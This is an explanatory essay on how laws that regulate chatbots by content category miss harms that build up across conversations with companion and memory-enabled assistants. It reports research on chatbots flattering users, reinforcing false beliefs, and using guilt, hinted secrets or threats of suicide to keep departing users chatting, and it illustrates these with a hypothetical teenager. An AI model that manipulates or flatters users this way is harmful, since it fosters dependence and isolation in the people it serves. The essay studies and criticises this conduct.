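# Content Rules and Relationship Harms: How the Law Governs Chatbots That Adapt to Their Users

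## Rules written for publications, and chatbots that adapt to their users

Rules on harmful speech usually work by category. A legislature lists the kinds of material it forbids, such as incitement to violence or sexual images of children, and an official, a judge or a company's moderators decide whether each item belongs on the list. A content-category rule works well for a banned book, because an official can identify the offending chapter and have the copies removed from sale. It is poorly suited to a chatbot that never writes a forbidden sentence but, over two months of nightly conversation, increasingly fits its replies to what a lonely user wants to hear, until that user seeks no other company. This is a relationship harm, meaning one that comes from the course of many exchanges and cannot be found in any single message. Since 2023, China, the European Union and several US states have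 adopted rules that bear on such harms, and they have taken quite different approaches.

### What a content-category rule takes for granted

A ban on a book depends on several facts about books. The text does not change after printing, so a judgment about it remains valid. Every reader gets the same text, so one official can review it for all of them, either before it goes on sale or after a complaint. The grounds for the ban are in the text itself, so the official can tell whether a chapter explains how to build a bomb without knowing anything about the readers. Finally, an author wrote the text and a publisher decided to print it, so someone is responsible for those particular words.

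These conditions never held perfectly. Two people can interpret the same novel very differently, and social media has long shown each user a different feed rather than a common text. But the posts in a feed exist whether or not a given user sees them, and a moderator can judge a single post on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, distinguishes older platforms, which mediate between the people who make content and the people who consume it, from conversational systems, which are themselves parties to the conversation.

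### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to estimate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. When a user sends a message, software run by the operator (the company that provides the chatbot) assembles a text for the model to continue. This text starts with the operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. The software then adds whatever the product has stored about the user, followed by the conversation so far, ending with the new message. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

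The model samples each token from a distribution p(next token | S, M, C, R), where S is the instructions, M the memory, C the conversation and R the part of the reply already written. Two users of the same product and version may well share the model and S, but their M and C differ, so they get different behaviour even when they type the same words.

Memory stores what a user said earlier and feeds it into later replies. Personalization is broader and covers any adjustment of replies to information about a particular user. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), tested the effects of both. The researchers randomly assigned 992 people to three groups and had them discuss human relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions. The second group's chatbot received a summary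 of all the user's earlier sessions in its system prompt, updated at the end of each day. The third group's chatbot received a sketch of the user based on an intake questionnaire. For example, a score on a psychological scale called "need for cognition" might become "likes mental challenges".

Commercial products do much the same. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In April 2024, the company introduced saved memories, short notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later, it added a background process that compiles what seems useful from past chats without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. The announcement compares answers with and without memory. In one example, a user wants help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip.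 Without memory, ChatGPT suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and the food-stall centres. With memory, it suggests a bird park and a night safari because the user photographs wildlife, and favours restaurants that take reservations because the user dislikes cramped solo seating.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a similar design. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics as the user chats and carries them into new conversations. This feature is on by default for individual plans, but it leaves out health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in.

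### Where the comparison with a book fails

An official judging a chatbot has no fixed text to read, because the chatbot generates each reply on request and can give a different one if asked again. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions. One described pressing the retry button after a refusal until the request went through on the fifth attempt. The operator can also change the model for all users at once. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, another interviewee felt that a companion was "being ripped out of my arms".

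The official also cannot find out what other users experience by opening a new account to test the product, because the test shows only how the chatbot behaves towards a stranger.

Checks before release have the same problem. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared assistants with and without memory and found that even harmless memories made them more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories, so passing a check without memory doesn't show that an assistant would pass with it. Some faults appear only in live use. Before their main experiment, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and saw in the conversations that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content. They rewrote the instructions for every group to stop this.

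Complaints are a weak substitute. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that these conversations are private and persistent, so outsiders don't come across them as they might a book or a post. A user who does complain may be unable to hand over everything that shaped the reply. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that answers can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The list of sources below an answer may be incomplete, and it disappears when the user shares the conversation by link, so a regulator who receives the link sees the conversation without the stored information that shaped it.

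Even with the full record, a regulator could not tell from a chatbot's words alone whether they were harmful. "I'm here whenever you need me" is kind to one user but may give another, who has stopped answering friends' calls, one more reason not to ring back. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, forthcoming 2027) calls such weaknesses in users "emergent vulnerabilities", meaning that they arise through the interaction and cannot be fully specified in advance. A law that protects fixed groups such as children will therefore miss some of the people at risk, and a list of forbidden sentences will miss most of what endangers them.

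It is also hard to identify an author or publisher. An operator chooses the model, its training, the instructions and the memory system, but no employee chooses the sentences that a given user reads. The user seldom chooses what the system remembers, either. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that only 84, about 4%, followed an explicit request to store, change or delete something. The software had made the rest unprompted. The study detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save", so it could have missed less direct ones, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, with about 95% of 7,051 updates made without a command. Just over half of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined held psychological information, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly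 over career decisions. Since no one decides to publish a given reply, any responsibility for it will have to rest on the design of the system.

Memory does not explain all of this. In the DeepMind experiment, how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it. Personalization added little to those changes, though it did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The experiment covered only five days of paid sessions on assigned topics, so it does not rule out larger effects from personalization over months of private use. Still, it suggests that a law that only required chatbots to turn memory off would leave part of the problem in place.

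### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A companion chatbot is one that companies offer, or people use, for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are the usual examples. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the Chinese product Doubao, is offered for any task, but people may also use it as a companion.

Laws differ on which chatbots count as AI companions, and so do published definitions. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, defines them by design, as chatbots built for personalised and emotionally engaging interaction. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) defines them by use, and includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Under that definition, ChatGPT is a companion for some users and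 a tool for spreadsheet work for others. It can also become a companion over time. Fraser and colleagues note that people often start with practical requests and only later embrace the relationship. They add that many of the most dramatic cases of harm involved general-purpose products, which is a strong reason not to write laws for specialised apps alone.

Companion apps and general-purpose assistants also differ commercially. Replika and Kindroid sell subscriptions with extras such as better memory, so they are selling the bond itself and, as Eom and colleagues argue, have an incentive to keep it going. For the operator of a general-purpose assistant, companionship is a side effect, and a routine model update can break a user's attachment.

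About a third of US teenagers describe AI chatbots as a source of friendship or emotional support, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. Such figures need some care, because sources describe the survey's headline number, 72%, differently. *The Law of Attachment* gives it as the share of teenagers who have used "AI chatbots", while *Breaking Down The CHAT Act* (Sparzynski and Frei, 2025) gives it as the share who have used "an AI companion".

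### The criticism of content-based regulation

Legal scholars have criticised the laws for this mismatch. Fraser and colleagues argue that content-led rules work by finding and removing individual items, whereas the harms of companion chatbots "rarely arise from isolated utterances". Emotional dependence, an increasingly firm false belief or the neglect of real friends can develop gradually from messages that a moderator would approve individually. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, raised a similar objection to Britain's Online Safety Act, under which the regulator Ofcom treats AI-generated content like any other user content.

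Eom and colleagues write that content-based regulation treats harm as "a property of specific outputs rather than relational dynamics". They credit the point to Greta Sparzynski and Tarmio Frei, doctoral researchers at Bucerius Law School, but the article they cite, *Breaking Down The CHAT Act*, does not really make it. The article describes a US Senate bill that would keep explicit sexual content from minors and require age checks, hourly notices that the user is talking to an AI, and the display of a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. It raises concerns about privacy, free speech, conflict with state laws, and the bill's unclear definition, which might or might not cover ChatGPT and Gemini.

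A month earlier, *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) criticized reliance on disclosure, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Frei and Sparzynski argue that the duty may not apply where any reasonable person would already know, as users of a well-known chatbot usually do. Knowing also does not prevent attachment. People credit a program with feelings even when they understand that it is a program, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. Frei and Sparzynski would add limits on addictive features, a duty of loyalty to the user, and oversight that flags "problematic relational patterns". They object more to disclosure labels than to lists of forbidden content, but like the later critics, they want a remedy that considers the relationship.

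The criticism still leaves a role for the lists. Fraser and colleagues call content moderation necessary but insufficient, and concede that nobody has yet settled how often true dependency occurs. The interviews by Eom and colleagues even lend the lists some support, because the most pervasive harm that participants had already suffered was unsolicited sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content, which a moderator can find in a single message. Dependence was mostly a risk until a model change turned it into distress. The sample was small and came from Reddit communities of people who had stayed with their companions, so it misses those who left after serious harm. The remaining criticism is that the lists catch some real harms but miss a large class of others.

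### The legal techniques and the main laws

Lawmakers and courts now work with six techniques:

- A content-category rule lists kinds of forbidden output and asks of each item whether it belongs to one of them.
- An effect-based rule forbids conduct because of what it does to a person, whatever the words were; the EU's ban on manipulative AI is one, and BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) notes that it requires "significant harm".
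- Disclosure and reminder rules make the operator tell users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take breaks or refer them to a crisis service.
- A feature rule forbids or requires a particular design feature, such as simulated emotion or the reuse of personal disclosures.
- A risk-assessment duty obliges the operator to look for foreseeable harms, reduce them and document the work, often under audit.
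- Product liability lets injured people or their families sue afterwards over a design defect, a flaw in the design that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, and Steigman (2026), in *Addictive by Design?*, reports a proposal by the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero to treat harmful companion algorithms in this way.

Age checks can accompany any of them. The main laws, in order of date, are these:

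- August 2023: China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the 2023 Measures) take effect.
- February 2025: the prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act begin to apply. The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI follows in August 2026.
- 5 November 2025: New York's AI companion law (Article 47 of its General Business Law) takes effect, the first such state law according to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.
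- January 2026: California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, takes effect.
- 15 July 2026: China's Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services (the 2026 Measures) take effect. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the draft, which appeared in the last days of 2025.
- 2026: New York adds Article 48, a ban on unsafe companion features for minors.

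The EU has no law specific to AI companions, though Negreiro and Anaç note that its Digital Services Act and its data protection regulation may apply alongside the AI Act. In the United States, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law. US senators introduced a second version of the federal CHAT Act in July 2026, which the Office of Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes as a tiered, risk-based framework for protecting minors.

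## How harm builds up across many conversations

Dana, a hypothetical 16-year-old, uses a general-purpose assistant with memory for eight weeks. In week 1 it helps with her homework. In week 3 she tells it about a quarrel with a friend, and the next day it brings up the quarrel before she does. In week 5 it writes that it missed her and that it understands her better than her friends do. In week 6 she says goodbye and it answers, "already leaving?" Over the eight weeks her daily use grows from 20 minutes to 3 hours, and she stops seeing her friends. No message is sexual, mentions self-harm, or denies that the assistant is an AI.

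### Why a filter for single messages never fires

Suppose the operator passes every message through a filter, a program that estimates how closely a text matches each kind of forbidden content. The filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for sexual content, self-harm, violence, harassment and false claims to be human. It blocks any message that reaches 0.80 in any category. Dana's conversations might score as follows (all the numbers are invented):

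| Week | What happens | Daily use | Highest score of any message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Homework, including an essay on the First World War | 20 minutes | 0.21 (violence) |
| 3 | The assistant raises the quarrel unasked | 40 minutes | 0.07 (harassment) |
| 5 | It writes that it missed her and understands her better than her friends do | 90 minutes | 0.12 (claim to be human) |
| 6 | "Already leaving?" | 2 hours | 0.04 (harassment) |
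| 8 | Dana no longer sees her friends | 3 hours | 0.05 (harassment) |

The filter fires only when a message scores at least 0.80 in some category, and even the highest-scoring message here, the war essay, comes nowhere close. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.20, the filter would block the essay and still let "already leaving?" through. Adding up the scores over the weeks would not help, because the total grows with any kind of use, and a student who wrote about wars for three hours a day would soon have a higher total than Dana. The scores don't measure what has changed, such as how long she stays and who starts the personal topics. Her friends' absence may not show up in the conversations at all.

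The example also doesn't show whether the assistant caused Dana's withdrawal. She fell out with a friend in week 3 and might have withdrawn from the whole group whatever the assistant wrote. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines harm as leaving people worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. No one can observe those alternatives for a single person, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized experiment, they assign chatbots by chance, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbots. A survey may find that heavy users are lonelier, but loneliness could have led them to the chatbot. Interviews and forum posts give the most detail about what a user and a chatbot said to each other, but they are the least useful for estimating how often such exchanges happen.

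### Reuse of what the user disclosed

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). Six had since ended the relationship, and 13 shared excerpts from their chats. One woman said that her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned days or weeks before, which made her feel that he had really remembered. A former Replika user said that the app grew more endearing as it learned about her, until it was "more than a tool". Dana's week 3 follows this pattern. Recalling the quarrel makes the chatbot seem concerned, so she confides more, which gives it more to recall later.

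Experiments support part of this loop. In a five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that memory added little to closeness. They also counted the pieces of personal information in people's messages, which rose by about 0.16 per session in the group without memory and 0.25 in the group with it. The participants seem not to have noticed, since both groups rated the intimacy of their conversations similarly. But this analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the groups' averages over the whole study (3.34 items against 3.04) was just short of statistical significance.

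*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports similar results from a longer trial, which assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity and varying its strength. They also varied whether the chatbot had access to earlier chats. According to the summary by Akbulut and colleagues, relationship-seeking behaviour had some effect on attachment. Memory had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it did make them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and as conscious. Within a month, then, memory seems to affect what people tell a chatbot and how they see it more than their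 social and emotional health.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The experimental evidence that sycophancy causes social harm is stronger than the evidence that memory does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One study followed a sample matched to the US census for three weeks. Over that time, users of a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

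When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better. Operators that follow user ratings will therefore tend to keep the flattery, and regulators who wait for complaints will receive few.

The interviews by Chen and Hiniker show how this works in a single exchange. One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often. Another turned to her companion because she could count on it to side with her against a boyfriend. A moderator would not object to either reply, and a good friend might give either one once, but the problem is that the companion took the user's side every time.

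Memory can strengthen a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies were worded more deferentially and agreeably with memory on than with it off, whatever the user's background. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement in some models. It found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model is poor at building profiles. Information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic either. Since models differ this much, engineers can probably reduce the problem while keeping memory.

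Memory also lets a chatbot base its flattery on what a user has told it before. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that tailoring turns generic flattery into something individually meaningful. Instead of telling Dana that she is a good listener, which it could say to anyone, a chatbot that remembers her earlier conversations can tell her that she was the only one who tried to make peace after the quarrel.

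### Mutual reinforcement of false beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user can make the user more certain, and that certainty then shapes the chatbot's next reply. Suppose that after the quarrel Dana thinks it 60% likely that her friends mock her behind her back. She tells the assistant, and it agrees. She treats its agreement as a second opinion, twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, her odds double from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. The assistant stores the suspicion and brings it up again. After two more such conversations, her odds are 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the assistant would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be at 60%.

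There is good evidence only for the chatbot's half of this loop. The study of interaction context measured how far models agree with users and did not follow anyone's beliefs over time. The false beliefs among the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were mostly about the companion itself. One companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth". Another assured its user that it would find her at once if it entered the real world, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". A third user, in a relationship with ChatGPT, said that he and the companion both knew she was virtual, but that her messages still moved him deeply. His case supports Frei and Sparzynski's objection to relying on disclosure.

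### Emotional appeals when the user leaves

Dana's week 6 closely resembles a pattern in published research. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether users say goodbye at all. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it exceeded half among the most engaged users.

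They then tested six popular apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the user. It held 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the farewell put emotional pressure on the user to stay, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. (The abstract gives 37% of 1,200 farewells, but that percentage excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the share to about 31%.) The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies appealed to the companion's feelings, tempted the user with a secret or described grabbing the user by the arm.

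The pressure appeared after only four exchanges, so it did not come from a long relationship. These apps apply it to new users by default. A regulator could therefore find it by opening a new account, which would not reveal most of what happens to Dana. Flourish does not use this pressure, which shows that a companion app can work without it.

To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie was randomly assigned to answer politely or with one of five manipulative lines. The table below gives the averages for the polite answer and two of the manipulative ones. Cohen's d is the difference in time spent compared with the polite group, measured in standard deviations.

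| Jessie's answer | Further time in the chat | Further messages sent | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | – |
| "You're leaving already?" and a reproach | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.02 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, as they would with a human being, and one reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

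This is strong evidence that the technique delays people but weak evidence that it harms them. An extra 27 seconds after one paid session with an unfamiliar chatbot is far less than three hours a day. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, so they may drive some users away in the long run. Nobody has measured how the tactics affect a teenager who hears such a line every night from an assistant she has confided in.

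The testimony that Chen and Hiniker collected is again the nearest substitute. One young man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what had made it worry. A Character.AI user's companion threatened to kill itself if she left. A self-harm filter could have caught that threat, but it would have let through the ChatGPT companion's question.

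### Displacement of other people

Much of the worry about Dana is that the assistant has replaced her friends. The best-known test of this is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each group had one of three versions of the product (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

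The differences that came from random assignment were small. The two voices were associated with slightly less loneliness than text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotional dependence (−0.07 and −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). These comparisons are imperfect because the analysis held daily use constant, although the voices had themselves led people to talk for longer. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than conversations on topics they chose freely (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06). The lower dependence is evidence against the assumption that intimate subjects increase dependence. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence, so a chatbot that helps with homework is not obviously safer than one that discusses personal subjects.

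The finding closest to Dana's case is a correlation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier (0.03), socialized less (−0.05) and were more dependent (0.10), after adjusting for their starting levels. Nobody assigned them to spend more time, so loneliness during the month could have caused the heavier use. Participants also spent far less time with the chatbot than Dana's three hours a day, averaging 5.3 minutes, with the heaviest user at 28 minutes.

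Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had chosen to use Character.AI and analyzed 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of them. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, in 2026.

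People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being (0.27), while those who used them mainly for companionship had lower well-being (−0.48), a gap about as large as the one between single people and others in the same analysis (−0.47). The gap was larger among companionship users who chatted more intensively or disclosed more, but only when the researchers relied on people's stated main purpose, not when they classified people's own descriptions of the relationship. People with few close ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and there was no sign that this made up for having few close ties.

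The researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek out AI companions. Stanford HAI's own news story, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further. It quotes the senior researcher, Diyi Yang, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a survey taken at a single moment can't establish that using AI made them lonelier.

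In *Living with AI Companions*, a follow-up by the same team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number whose descriptions pointed to companionship had risen from 173 to 217. Those who had used the chatbot intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

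The follow-up also estimates how much chatbot use might lower well-being by displacing time with other people. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and more time with others was associated with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on well-being of roughly −0.02, which is statistically significant but very small. The second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so it cannot show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have fared differently.

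Other long studies also find both comfort and decline. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study of Replika users that combined Reddit posts with interviews. Users valued the unfailing support, but signs of distress in their online language increased. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that such support makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, until people "stop reaching out". Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which found that lonely people turned to chatbots for companionship and that this may have made them lonelier. If so, loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, and a survey designed to identify only one direction of cause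 would be misguided.

Aledavood's explanation has some experimental support, including the fall in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues adds more. People whose chatbot had memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, and so did people whose chatbot had no personalization. The group whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire showed no such drop for friends and experts. The researchers suspect that a chatbot that recites facts from a form seems like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person and so competes with people. That is a guess, but it suggests that how an operator personalizes a chatbot can matter as much as whether it does.

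*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of users' own accounts, with 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. Its results are based on 8,207 interactions between a person and a companion chatbot, which a language model picked out from the posts. The model then sorted each interaction by the role the companion played and checked it for six signs of behavioural addiction, such as anxiety when access ends. When the companion played a romantic partner, users often managed their moods through it (38% of interactions). Disruption of offline life was more common when the companion acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%), roles that a general-purpose assistant easily falls into.

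These are percentages of posts, so they don't show how many users have a problem. Well over half of the posts came from a single Replika forum. The model identified the signs of addiction, matching human judgments 80% of the time, and the standard for counting something as a sign was low. The researchers counted two signs in a post by someone who wrote that after sending a companion a picture of a burrito they were "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work".

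Displacement may also be fairly rare. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) reports a survey of 750 people in Britain, in which about 1 in 50 said they had chosen time with an AI companion over time with a real person. Nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support. Even a small share of a billion users is a great many people, but a law that applies to every user will mostly affect people who have not experienced displacement.

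### Grief when an operator changes or ends a companion

A user who relies on a companion can lose it overnight. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). In five Reddit communities, that study found more than 80,000 posts about the end of a relationship with a companion. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) gave up companions whose personalities had shifted after a platform change. One compared it to suddenly losing a close friend, and another has not tried such a relationship since.

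Much smaller changes can hurt too. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that even a minor glitch "could be a devastating blow to the bond between us". The study's 16 participants are labelled in the same way as Chen and Hiniker's and may be the same people, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence. All of this is self-report, but it is easier here than elsewhere to accept that the change caused the distress, because the operator made the change on a known date for its own reasons and the distress came afterwards.

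Changing a companion to protect its user can cause grief, which complicates any remedy. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes the case of an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. An update then made the chatbot less warm and more distant. The user knew it was not human but still felt rejected and manipulated, and left. The update did roughly what a worried parent would want for Dana. In another post, which Agarwal and colleagues quote, a user wrote that he was "in shock" when his companion thanked him for sharing good news and added that he should also tell real people.

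A rule that keeps a chatbot from encouraging reliance does the user little harm in the first weeks, but applying it in the second year takes away something the user already relies on, as Chinese users would find in July 2026. *"Death" of a Chatbot* notes that no major companion platform has designed a deliberate ending to these relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* finds a model for one in some later versions of the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children grieved when the original died of neglect, but in these versions the pet grew up, found a partner and moved out.

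### Relief of loneliness, and attachment that does no harm

Many people turn to chatbots because they are lonely, and some feel better for it. De Freitas and colleagues criticize how companions handle farewells, but they also cite their own earlier research showing that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, loneliness fell slightly on average, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues concede that the holidays or the season could explain the change. In the Reddit posts, the model identified slightly more statements of benefit (11,245) than of harm (10,852). One writer with an eating disorder credited a companion with encouraging her to eat and keep taking her medication. An autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion understood his troubles with his family and was worth the $40 he paid.

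Use does not always escalate, either. Average daily use in the OpenAI and MIT trial hardly changed over the four weeks. About a quarter of those who answered the follow-up survey by Zhang and colleagues had stopped using Character.AI within the year. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes people whose use grew, including one who started with a cookie recipe and ended up with several chatbots as "extensions of their emotional workload". It also describes someone who used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to make sense of social situations, and then no longer needed it. The evidence does not show that Dana's eight weeks are typical.

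Some would deny that attachment is an injury at all. People rely on spouses, friends and dogs and would suffer badly if they lost them, but they don't call that reliance damage. Eom and colleagues treat reliance as part of what makes any relationship matter. They distinguish between irritation, the risk of harm, and harm that has already happened, and they class growing dependence as a risk. The comparison in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives a similar answer. A widower who talks to a companion every evening and still has lunch with his daughter on Sundays is attached, and he may well be better off than he would be without it. Taking the companion away would certainly cause him a loss, while the harm this is meant to prevent might never happen.

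This seems right for adults, but it assumes that the user would, on reflection, accept the reliance. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now and also wants to quit. The participants who repeatedly told Jessie they were leaving but went on typing were in a mild version of that position. A law for adults therefore needs more than attachment as grounds to act, such as pressure the user is trying to resist, difficulty cutting down, or the loss of other parts of life.

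The argument from free choice is weaker for a 16-year-old, since the law already limits what minors may decide for themselves. The evidence is also weaker, because the British trial, the OpenAI and MIT trial, the farewell experiments and both Character.AI surveys all studied adults. Anything they suggest about Dana is an inference from older people. Emotional dependence is usually understood to involve both losing touch with friends and finding it hard to stop using the chatbot. Dana has lost touch with her friends, but her conversations contain no evidence that she would find it hard to stop, because in eight weeks she has never tried.

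## How a list of forbidden content is enforced: China's generative AI rules of 2023

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (the 2023 Measures) took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They are the clearest case of a content-category rule applied to AI, because Chinese standards bodies have since turned the Measures' list of forbidden content into tests with sample sizes and pass marks.

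### The forbidden categories and where they come from

Article 4 of the Measures contains five groups of obligations:

- Services must uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of national virtues. They may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the country's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity or false and harmful information.
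- Operators must prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity, faith, sex, age or health, when they design, train and run a service.
- Services must respect intellectual property, trade secrets and fair competition.
- Services must not endanger other people's physical or psychological well-being, or infringe their rights to their image, reputation, privacy and personal information.
- Operators must work to make the service more transparent and its content more accurate and reliable.

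Much of this list is older than chatbots. The technical document that first put it into practice is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, issued by TC260, the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body. It takes the term "illegal and unhealthy information" from an earlier regulation, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which name 11 types of illegal and 9 types of unhealthy information. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compares a draft of TC260-003 with the older content rules. The prohibitions generally match, though the draft is more detailed in places and does not copy every item.

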